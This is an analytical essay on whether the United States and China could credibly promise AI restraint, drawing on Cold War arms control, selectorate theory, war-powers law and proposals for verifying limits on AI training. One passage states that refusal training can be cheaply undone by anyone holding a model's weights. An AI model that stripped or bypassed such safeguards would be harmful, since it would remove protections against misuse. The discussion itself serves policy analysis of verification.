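Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, accept that American promises are more reliable than Chinese ones and see this as a reason for the United States not to make any. They argue that Americans would more or less obey limits on AI because the rule of law backs treaties there, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. In their view, Beijing would favour an agreement because it intended to cheat and because a slowdown would help it catch up. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet behaviour in the Cold War, when, they write, US institutions ruled out American cheating while agreements were in effect.

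The Soviet record gives them some strong evidence. After joining the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. It also built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty. But Soviet compliance was evidently much better when the other side could check. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed on-site inspections, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

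A closer parallel for China is its record on CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas banned by the Montreal Protocol. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced a large part of an unexpected rise in global emissions to two Chinese provinces. Emissions fell after the authorities cracked down on illegal producers. China had failed to enforce a treaty on its own companies, as Dodge and Hochberg would expect, but it corrected the failure after foreign scientists exposed it. Training an AI model releases no distinctive gas that outsiders could detect, so this precedent helps only if there is some other way to monitor compliance.

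The American half of the argument depends on what the promise covers. A statutory cap on training would bind American companies fairly well, because they have lawyers, their employees might report a breach, and courts can fine them. If China secretly ignored the same cap, the United States would be at a real disadvantage. The US government can sometimes restrain companies even without a new law. Dodge and Hochberg describe how a letter from the Commerce Department in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from public release.

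The law is much less likely to stop a president from using AI against a rival. Courts have repeatedly dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress over military action, usually without deciding whether the action was legal. An American president can also leave a treaty without violating it, as Bush did by giving notice. The asymmetry that Dodge and Hochberg describe is therefore strongest for a promise not to build and weakest for a promise not to exploit a lead, which is the promise Beijing would most want the law to enforce.

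If Dodge and Hochberg are right about both countries, China should believe an American promise but the United States should not believe a Chinese one, so Washington would refuse to sign an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should move as quickly as possible and deny China chips and other technology. Their argument is weaker against assurances that the United States could give alone, such as making it harder for a president to launch a surprise attack. China would have promised nothing in return, so it could not gain an advantage by breaking its word.

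### Limits on a president's power to attack

Patell and Guest propose several reforms of this kind. The most direct would give Congress a larger role before a first strike, which they define as any attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

The Constitution requires Congress to approve a war, but presidents have often used "limited" force without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, they must then report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. To avoid these requirements, government lawyers argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply, and that the strikes on Syria in 2018 were too small to be a war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration also said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme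 in 2025. It justified the attack partly as defending another country, and Patell and Guest warn that a future president could use the same reasoning to exploit an AI advantage on behalf of an ally.

They suggest a narrow law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, or a stronger one giving Congress more authority over the decision. The wording would matter a great deal. A bill proposed in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. It might not cover an AI-designed attack, which could involve no soldiers or end within hours.

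Consultation is also weaker than a veto. Members of Congress could object, and a president who ignored them might suffer more politically. But as Tsebelis's point about preferences implies, consultation would offer no protection if the majority in Congress also wanted to exploit the lead. The reform would therefore be most reassuring when the president's opponents control Congress, as they will from January 2027.

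A president might avoid a public war altogether by using covert action, such as a cyber-attack that the government never acknowledges. By default, the president must notify the intelligence committees of Congress before a covert action begins. Patell and Guest identify three exceptions:

- In "extraordinary circumstances", the president can tell only the "Gang of Eight", a small group of senior members of Congress.
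- If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires an explanation "in a timely fashion", without defining how long that is.
- After 180 days, the president can continue to keep the wider committees uninformed by telling the Gang of Eight that the circumstances still apply.

Together, these exceptions could keep most of Congress in the dark indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest replacing "a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline, abolishing the 180-day exception, and notifying the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force. Even then, members who learned of a planned attack in a classified briefing could not easily warn the public, so voters would have no chance to object. The reform would rely on a few informed people in government to persuade or obstruct the president.

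The Pentagon might hide the weapons themselves inside a Special Access Program, the kind it uses to protect its most sensitive secrets. The Secretary of Defense can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes, and then only the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff members of each relevant committee are told about them. Patell and Guest would forbid such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They would also have the Pentagon declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression, and would include the official in charge of defence policy in talks with rivals. A programme could still escape the ban on waivers if officials did not classify its weapon as derived from AI, and that classification may become a matter of opinion once AI contributes to nearly all military research.

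Some of these changes would not need Congress. A president could adopt a policy against first strikes in a national security memorandum or in the military's standing rules of engagement. This would be quick, but the next president could cancel the policy as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's AI order. A statute would be harder to remove, but Congress has failed to pass war-powers bills introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023. The president would also have to sign away some of the office's power, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override a veto.

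## How leaders answer for their choices in democracies and autocracies

In experiments, voters punish a broken promise of restraint only lightly, and Congress and the courts often cannot stop a leader from breaking one. But leaders also answer for results. A president might be popular after breaking a promise if the country ended up richer and safer, and would be in serious trouble after an AI disaster even if they had kept every promise. Punishment for bad results can make restraint more credible even if nobody remembers the promise, as long as breaking it would probably end badly and the leader would suffer for it.

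### Why leaders with many supporters fear failure

Selectorate theory is the best-known explanation of why failure worries some leaders more than others. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition depends on the electoral rules. In a single-party state, the coalition may be a small group of powerful officials.

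A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as national security. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to each citizen. If the leader needs only ten supporters, each can get $100 and will prefer the money, but if the leader needs 100, each would get only $10 and will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when the leader needs 50, and a leader who needs more than that has to deliver policies that work.

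The selectorate affects loyalty because people who desert a leader for a challenger can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. In the model, their chance of getting one is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 100 supporters out of 10,000, a deserter has a 1% chance of keeping the privileges, so supporters will tolerate a lot of failure. If the ruler needs just over half of the 10,000, the chance is about 50%, and supporters have much less to fear from a change of leader.

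Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) apply the theory to war in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*. They argue that democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win, because they are more likely than autocrats to lose office after a defeat. For the same reason, democratic leaders put more resources into a war than autocrats do once they are in it.

Neither prediction clearly favours restraint in an AI race. If voters see leadership in AI as a matter of national security, the theory implies that an American president will race harder than a Chinese leader, who could make up for falling behind by rewarding a few powerful people. If voters mainly want protection from AI accidents, the president has more reason to slow down. In 2026 polls, Americans wanted both AI leadership and protection from accidents. Democratic caution about starting wars also gives Beijing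 little reassurance, since a president with a decisive strategic advantage would expect to win.

### When a leader's interests differ from the country's

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of one faces the same trade-off as the country. A dictator who keeps much of the plunder has a bias above one, and an elected leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below one.

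For example, suppose two countries are each worth 100 and equally likely to win a war between them. The war would cost each country 10, and the winner would take 30 from the loser. Each can expect to gain 15 (half of 30) and lose 25 (the cost of 10, plus half of 30), so neither country as a whole should want to fight.

| | Share of gains | Share of costs | Bias | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
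| Leader who fears losing office | 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Leader with the same interests as the country | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Leader who keeps extra spoils | 2% | 1% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Only the third leader wants a war. The other country could buy this leader off with a payment of 2.5, much less than the 10 it expects to lose by fighting. But if the bargain isn't binding, the leader can take the payment and attack anyway. Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased countries can always avoid war if they can make binding agreements. Without them, even two unbiased countries may fight. Accountability therefore reduces a leader's temptation to break a promise, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem.

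A decisive strategic advantage could also remove the difference between accountable and unaccountable leaders. If one of the countries in the example were certain to win, it would gain 30 and lose only 10 from fighting. Its leader would want to attack even with a bias of 0.5, and would no longer need to fear defeat.

Elections do not guarantee an unbiased leader. A leader who seems keen to fight can extract more from other countries, so voters may prefer one. In Jackson and Morelli's model, when countries can make payments to each other, at least one chooses a biased leader. In *Bargaining with a Biased Autocrat*, Krainin and Slinkman (2017) extend the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, and find that a country able to choose its leader will always choose one biased towards war. By the same reasoning, Americans who do not want to dominate China might still elect a president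 who seems willing to, hoping for a better deal.

### What happens to leaders who lose power

In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that about 8% of leaders who left office under their country's normal rules suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those whom opponents forced out, typically in a coup. Coups and autocracy don't always go together, but a leader who can lose an election usually has a safe way to leave.

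Goemans also found that international conflict hardly affects the chance of losing office in the normal way but strongly affects the chance of a violent or forced removal. This fits poorly with selectorate theory, in which democratic leaders have the most to fear from defeat. Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sides with the selectorate theorists, citing strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than autocrats to lose power after losing a war. Even if both findings are right, autocrats may still fear defeat more, because they have so much more to lose. Suppose losing the AI race made a president 30 percentage points more likely to lose an election and a dictator ten points more likely to fall in a coup. On Goemans' figures, the risk of exile, jail or death would rise by about two points for the president and eight for the dictator.

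That fear can make leaders more dangerous. In earlier work, Goemans asked why the German and Russian governments kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. The explanation lay in what the leaders expected to happen to them after losing office, rather than in the risk of losing it. A frightened ruler may also start a conflict to deal with enemies at home. Idi Amin's troops invaded Tanzania in 1978 while pursuing mutineers from his own army, and observers at the time thought he mainly wanted to save himself from that army.

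Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, propose a general theory that leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome has less effect on their hold on power and when losing power would be less bad for them. The theory correctly predicted which kinds of autocracy were more likely to be involved in wars.

The best argument in this area for trusting democracies may be that their leaders risk less personally if a policy fails. A president who agrees to a cap on AI, sees China catch up and loses the next election can still retire safely. A dictator who feared prison after a similar setback would have more reason to cheat on the cap. This argument has little to do with voters being strict. It applies to a promise not to build, but offers less reassurance about a promise not to exploit a lead, because a leader who exploits one successfully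 has no failure to answer for.

### Which way accountability pushes in an AI race

Racing can bring quick benefits through investment, economic growth and military contracts, while an accident might not happen for years. Suppose racing brings a country benefits worth 3 during the current presidential term but causes harm worth 8 on average after the president leaves office, with half of that harm falling abroad. The country's own share of the harm is 4, so racing leaves it worse off. A president who cares only about results during the term still gains 3 and races. To hold back, a president would need to give the later national harm at least three-quarters of its full weight.

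A ruler who expects to still be in power when the harm arrives has more reason to take it into account. But neither leader has to answer to the foreigners who suffer the other half of the harm. If racing brought a gain of 5 instead of 3, both leaders would race, although racing would still do the world more harm than good.

Voters may also fail to reward a leader who got the decision right. If a slowdown prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster, and the opposition can point to the growth the country missed. If a president chooses to race and an accident happens ten years later, people may instead blame whoever is in office then.

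Some drawbacks of racing appear early, such as the data centres that voters opposed in 2026. A president who slowed construction might therefore benefit before the next election, though moving the data centres elsewhere might satisfy the same voters.

Leaders' short time horizons can favour restraint when the alternative is to attack a rising rival. Levy points out that leaders face the political consequences of a war they start now but can pass the consequences of waiting on to their successors. This may make democratic leaders less inclined to fight a preventive war. A president who feared that China would take the lead in AI could leave the problem to the next president instead of bombing Chinese data centres. A president might also sign an agreement that would let China catch up gradually, because someone else would have to deal with the result.

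A ruler who expects to stay in power for 20 years cannot pass on the problem so easily. That long horizon makes the ruler worry more about accidents, but it also gives the ruler more reason to stop an American lead before it becomes overwhelming. Levy adds a reason to doubt that democratic leaders will always wait. People tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so an American president who thought the country was about to lose its position might gamble to keep it.

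### The case for trusting autocracies

Autocrats have to answer to someone too. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that a leader can face punishment at home without elections if three conditions hold:

- powerful people can work together to remove the leader without the leader finding out and punishing them first
- they disapprove of the leader's conduct
- foreign governments can see that the leader is vulnerable

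The Soviet Union met these conditions after Stalin. Senior officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after making sure that the secret police, which he did not personally control, would support them. Nearly all of them kept their jobs, so removing him did them little harm. In a personal dictatorship, the ruler controls the security services and hands out the top jobs, so officials could lose everything if he fell.

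Weeks tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If foreign governments take a threat seriously, they should be less likely to respond with military action. She estimated how likely a military response was to threats from each kind of government, allowing for differences in power and in what was at stake.

| Government making the threat | Chance of a military response |
|---|---|
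| Established democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party government | About 27% |
| Military government | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | 48% |

On these figures, threats from single-party governments are as believable as threats from democracies. Downes and Sechser later objected that such data contain few real threats, which weakens both this result and the evidence that democracies have an advantage. A larger problem is that Weeks studied threats rather than promises. Party officials who would remove a leader for bluffing might not mind if the leader broke a promise to Washington and won the arms race.

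Ordinary citizens can also matter in an autocracy. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they liked vague, tough talk even when nothing followed, and they approved more of restraint when the government said it would lead to success later.

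The last finding suggests that Beijing could make a limit on AI popular at home, perhaps by presenting it as patience. But a leader who told the public that China was holding back now to win later would also be telling American officials, who can follow the Chinese press, that the restraint was temporary.

Autocracies do cooperate with each other, and Haggard and Cottiero (2021) cite Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) as evidence. Mattes and Rodríguez argued that single-party governments make better partners than personal dictatorships because their leaders are more accountable and less free to change policy on a whim. In *Credible Autocracies*, Perry (2021) finds that party-dominated governments fight each other only about as often as democracies do.

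These results count heavily against the view that only democracies can keep the peace or a bargain. They are less informative about a deal between the United States and China, because many concern autocracies dealing with one another. Haggard and Cottiero also note that authoritarian governments sometimes cooperate to block democratisation. Such governments share an interest in keeping each other in power, which would be absent from an AI agreement with Washington.

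Continuity is probably the strongest argument that autocracies can make credible promises. Beatriz Magaloni's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008), in a review of earlier research, cites Barbara Geddes's view that party-based autocracies are more resilient than military or personal ones. A party that expects to govern for another 30 years will have to live with the reputation it earns today. It also has no opposition waiting to win an election and cancel its agreements.

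Leaders who stay in power can still change their minds, as Putin did over New START. Their rule also tends to end abruptly, and the record of alliances suggests that autocracies become less reliable when a new leader depends on different supporters. A long period without a change of leader may therefore delay the risk of a broken promise and concentrate it in a single succession.

### China under Xi

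China used to look like a good example of a single-party government whose leaders had to answer to their colleagues. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each handed over the party leadership, and senior officials had power bases of their own. Xi Jinping has changed much of this. China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader surrounded by allies. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, along with eight other senior officers.

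Weeks distinguishes single-party government from personal dictatorship partly by who controls the security services and whether careers depend on the leader's favour. China has moved towards personal rule on both counts, but it is not a pure case because it still has a party with its own rules and organisation. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how secure Xi is. A purge may mean he can remove anyone he likes or that he fears a plot. American officials can't rely on a threat to Xi from his colleagues if they can't tell whether it exists.

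The closest statistical test covers governments that combine a ruling party with one dominant leader, which Chyzh (2014) calls "bossism". These governments are more likely than democracies to sign international agreements but less likely to comply with them. Other autocracies differ little from democracies in either respect. If Xi's China is now such a government, the favourable evidence about single-party governments no longer applies to it.

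Chyzh also finds that governments of every kind are more willing to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, but less likely to comply with it. Chyzh treats this as strategic behaviour, and a government would plausibly take less care to honour a deal it expected its partner to break. Concentrated power in Beijing could therefore make an American promise to China less reliable, even if nothing changed in Washington.

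Still, these results are averages across many treaties, and an AI agreement might be unusual. Xi would have a strong reason to comply with a limit that protected the party from a technology it could not control. Debs and Goemans' theory also implies that a ruler whose position is secure whatever happens in the AI race can safely make concessions. Xi's security may therefore make it easier for him than for a weaker leader to accept a limit, but it would also make it hard for anyone in China to hold him to it.

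Xi Jinping's government has shown that it can reverse a major policy. In December 2022, after protests in several cities, it abandoned the strict COVID-19 controls it had defended for almost three years, and Xi kept his job. *Twisted Tongue* (2025), which draws on a survey experiment from that month, argues that persuasive propaganda can lose its force during such a reversal because the government contradicts itself. This may make an abrupt change embarrassing, but embarrassment does little harm to a leader who faces no election, and he would not have to explain a breach of an AI agreement if it stayed secret.

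Xi is 73 and has not publicly named a successor. Foreign governments know when an American president's term will end and can listen to the candidates beforehand. Washington has no comparable way to judge who will run China in ten years, or whether that person will depend on the same generals and officials.

### If AI weakens the checks on leaders

All of this assumes that presidents will still need voters and officials after their country has built advanced AI. That is doubtful if, as Katzke and Futerman warn, whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions. They add that racing would increase this danger, because the government would have to work quickly and in secret, leaving the public little chance to influence the project.

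Selectorate theory helps explain what might go wrong. Even an unpopular leader normally needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the government and workers to pay taxes. If AI systems could do most of this work, the leader would need fewer supporters. In the example with $1,000, cutting the coalition from 100 people to ten made private rewards more attractive than a public good. The number of people whose cooperation matters could fall sharply without any change to the constitution.

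The people AI replaced would include some of those best placed to enforce a promise of restraint. An officer can refuse an illegal order, and an analyst who learns about a secret attack can tell Congress. An AI system that simply follows instructions will do neither. If a president could plan and carry out an attack with a handful of loyal staff, compliance with the rules on informing congressional committees would depend on those few people.

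If democratic checks failed as the United States gained a lead, they would fail just when a promise not to exploit that lead became most tempting to break. Suppose working checks would stop any president from exploiting a decisive advantage, but there is a 30% chance that they will have failed by the time the United States has one. If an unchecked president would be as likely as not to exploit it, Beijing faces a 15% risk that the promise will be broken. That is above the 10% it would accept in the earlier example, even if American democracy works perfectly today.

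AI could make autocrats less dependent on their supporters too. A ruler with automated surveillance and machines that follow orders would have less to fear from party elders or generals, which would weaken the checks that made some single-party governments believable. The change might be greater in the United States because it has more accountability to lose. In that case, the democratic advantage would shrink, and Beijing would have good reason to treat a future American government's promises much as Washington treats Xi's.

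Katzke and Futerman's warning depends on their assumption that superintelligence would arrive as a sudden leap in power. If capabilities spread gradually among several companies and countries, no small group would control them all, and Congress and the courts would have time to respond. Even if the leap were sudden, voters and legislatures would still have their present powers during the period when a cap on development had to hold, but a promise not to exploit the finished technology would depend on whatever powers they had left afterwards.

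## Whether a rival can see that the promise is kept

Voters, legislators and party officials can punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint only if they find out. Suppose a leader could gain 2 by secretly exceeding a cap on AI training. If people at home were certain to discover the breach, a penalty of 2 would be enough to deter it. If they discovered only one breach in four, the penalty would have to be 8. The rival also needs to find out early enough to respond.

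### Why democracies should be easier to check

Democratic governments have trouble keeping secrets. Journalists publish leaks, opposition parties gain from exposing misconduct, legislators can demand documents, and whistleblowers have some legal protection. Foreign governments can learn what is exposed by reading the news.

A rival can learn something even when no scandal appears. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States is running a secret AI project, and a 60% chance that Americans would expose such a project within five years. If five years pass without a report, Beijing should lower its estimate to about 29%. If it thought the chance of exposure was only 10%, as it might be in a closed country, five years without a report would lower its estimate only to about 47%. Openness therefore reassures a rival only if the rival believes that the press and the legislature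 would expose a breach.

Domestic politics sometimes exposes a broken promise, but slowly. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and toxins in early 1970, the CIA secretly kept a small stock that included a shellfish toxin. The stock came to light only in Senate hearings in 1975 (Arab News, *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*), a delay of about five years, which would be a long time in an AI race.

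An AI project could be harder to expose than a store of toxin. The Pentagon can restrict knowledge of its most secret programmes to a few members of Congress and their staff. Companies also guard their methods from competitors, and can use a new model internally before announcing it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect AI breakthroughs to remain fairly public because companies profit from publicity. But they warn that a government could use this commercial work as cover for military projects.

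Some of what Beijing can see may have little to do with democracy. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks American AI projects are probably too poorly protected to stop Chinese spies from following their technical progress. He lists leaving out the strictest security measures as an option for people who want the two countries to hold each other back, partly because it would let rivals see what was happening. But a spy who can monitor a model may also be able to steal it.

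### Whether Soviet officials believed Nixon

The American renunciation of biological weapons is a hard test of whether openness reassures a suspicious rival. President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive programme. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal of the weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

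Britain proposed a treaty that would ban research on biological weapons and provide for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a final text that left out both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme, which came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some were reserve factories that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

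People who worked in the Soviet programme generally distrusted the American announcement. Alibek helped run Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of the programme. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." He and his colleagues noticed that an army medical unit had begun work at Fort Detrick, the old weapons centre in Maryland, and seemed to grow every year. The openness of American politics made them more suspicious, because press reports and transcripts of congressional hearings indicated that many prominent Americans also thought the weapons work was continuing.

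The Soviet authorities encouraged this belief. Zilinskas reports that scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

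The most senior Soviet officials may have known that the American programme had ended. Alibek came to think that they must have, since good intelligence services had found no real evidence of a programme. Zilinskas also reasons that the heads of the KGB and military intelligence would have known from raw reports, but did not necessarily tell the people making decisions. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for weapons. These are informed guesses, because the Soviet documents from the time of the decision are still secret.

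The United States also undermined its own promise. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a covert American programme was continuing. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and that the operation had stopped by mid-year.

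A history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that this deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the same book as finding that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. In 2014, however, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the deception could have expanded the work on anthrax without causing the violation.

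Soviet leaders either disbelieved Nixon, despite public disposal and a free press, or believed him and expanded their programme even though their main rival had given up its own. Neither possibility suggests that one country's openness is enough to secure restraint from another. Powerful people in the Soviet Union also had reasons to want the programme whatever the Americans did. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted the state to fund modern genetics and found that weapons were the best way to get its support.

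Even inspections persuaded only some of the Soviet visitors. In December 1991 Alibek joined a 13-member delegation that toured four American sites it had chosen. Before they left, the head of Biopreparat told one of them to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons". The visitors insisted on seeing a building that Soviet intelligence had identified as a possible test chamber, and found road salt in it. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, Alibek saw dusty, decaying equipment and a notebook from 1973, and concluded that the Americans had stopped making weapons. The military members, one of whom climbed a water tower to check that it was one, were not convinced.

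The Soviet Union was much harder to check from outside. The Federation of American Scientists describes American intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of doubtful value. In 1979 a leak from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, but the government still concealed the programme. The first insider to reveal it to the West defected in 1989, 17 years after the treaty was signed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while Britain and the United States protested.

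The comparative claim has some support. The US Senate exposed the CIA's small stock of toxins after five years, while no Soviet legislator or journalist exposed a far larger programme. But people in the Soviet programme did not conclude from the lack of proof against the United States that it was complying. Some Russian officials still suspect that the Americans moved the work to universities and companies. China could suspect the same of an American AI project, and a tour of government laboratories would not rule that out.

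### How inspections can make a state less safe

A government that distrusts the American press might still trust its own inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state can prove it is not building weapons by giving its rival enough access. They argue that states seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to make an attack easier.

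In their model, one state could secretly arm while the other monitors it. Suppose each attempt to build a new weapon lowers the state's payoff by 0.2 and has a one-in-five chance of success. Success would leave the state 7 better off than if its rival caught it and ended the agreement. Ignoring the discount for delay, the state gains an average of 1.2 per attempt (0.2 × 7 − 0.2).

The agreement is worth 2 to this state. The state loses that value if its attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes obvious, or if the attempt fails and monitoring catches it. If monitoring catches a share t of failed attempts, the average loss is 2 × (0.2 + 0.8t). Deterring cheating requires an average loss of at least 1.2, so monitoring must catch at least half of failed attempts.

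Suppose an agreement requires the monitoring state to be able to catch at least half of violations, but its satellites and spies would catch only 30%. Inspectors might raise this to 70%, but they might also learn where the inspected state keeps its radars and command posts. If the agreement is worth 5 to the monitoring state and an attack is worth 4, it will keep its word. If the inspectors' information raises the value of an attack to 6, it will attack. The agreement can therefore work only if some level of inspection would catch half of violations without making an attack worth more than 5.

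Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war.
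- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. Limits on large warships were more successful because spies could check them.
- In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. The superpowers agreed to inspections only when they thought these would reveal little else.

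Britain's refusal shows that a democracy can fear inspections too. But the United States might have less to lose from them than China, because much about its armed forces and companies is already public. A ruling party that depends on secrecy to control the country could see foreign inspectors as a threat to its hold on power, as Saddam did. In that case, China would be less willing than the United States to allow inspections, though it is the country Washington would most want to inspect.

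### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe say the trade-off is especially severe for AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI can be almost identical, so inspectors would need to look closely to tell them apart. But AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look could reveal a great deal. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, while one checking an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it.

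Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out arms control for AI in general, but think a project to build superintelligence would stand out. They expect it to need identifiable AI chips and the largest data centres, which other governments could find on satellite images, so confirming that the buildings existed would give away nothing new. A state could also keep the computers that train its most advanced models separate from those that run its military systems, so that inspectors would learn less about its armed forces. Because they see the race as a trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

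This answer is reasonable for a cap on the largest training projects, but less so for limits on how armies use AI. A satellite image cannot show whether a human approves a drone's targets, because the drone looks the same either way. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in major military operations therefore falls in the dead zone.

Even a superintelligence project might look like ordinary commercial work. Patell and Guest note that several American companies openly aim to build advanced AI. They could do so in the same data centres and with much the same methods that they use to build products for ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

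Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise rather than limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree that military systems must carry watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government business and keep access to valuable markets. Such markings could help inspectors check a rule about human control, but a state that intended to cheat could run military software on unmarked machines.

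### What outsiders could check

Researchers are looking for ways to verify claims about AI without exposing everything else. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, whose 2025 work Patell and Guest draw on, describe several kinds of check that could back each other up, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of this technology.

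| What a rival would want to know | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images | Images do not show what the chips are doing |
| How a known data centre uses its chips | Chip security features or attached monitors | Some of the technology is not ready |
| Whether a known model would help with an attack | Tests of the model | The owner could alter the model afterwards |
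| Whether a secret model exists | Tracking of chips and reports from insiders | A hidden data centre could escape both |

Patell and Guest think a rival would have to believe two things, which correspond to the third and fourth rows, before it could rely on American AI to refuse to help with an attack. Both are hard to verify. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo this training. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking that the government was still using the version they had tested.

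Ruling out a secret model is a different problem, because it means proving that something does not exist. Patell and Guest suggest that a rival might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. That would be invasive and would become less reliable if fewer chips were enough to train a dangerous model.

Chips could also enforce some limits automatically. Patell and Guest discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which could prevent an AI system from having particular capabilities. The technology's designers said in 2025 that it might take several more years to develop. Even if it worked, an AI system without obvious military abilities might still do scientific research that led to a weapon.

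Delaney points out that China could follow American AI development accurately and still misjudge its consequences, because nobody has experience of such technology. For example, inspectors might confirm that the United States had stayed below an agreed limit on computing power, but a better training method could still produce a much more capable model than either government expected.

### Whether technical checks would make regime type matter less

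Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring is good enough, a state does not need to trust its rival or know its rival's intentions, because it will discover cheating at once and can respond itself. A reliable monitor on a Chinese chip would be as informative as one on an American chip, even though Chinese voters cannot vote Xi out. Good technical checks on a cap on AI development would therefore remove much of the advantage that democracies might have in making credible promises.

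Checks that depend on people would work better in the United States than in China. An American engineer who discovered a secret data centre could approach a journalist, a member of Congress or a court. A Chinese engineer would have fewer safe options and might have to flee first, like the Soviet defector of 1989. If whistleblowers and independent auditors were an important part of the system, China would have better evidence about the United States than the United States had about China. Washington would then need more technical monitoring in China to be equally confident.

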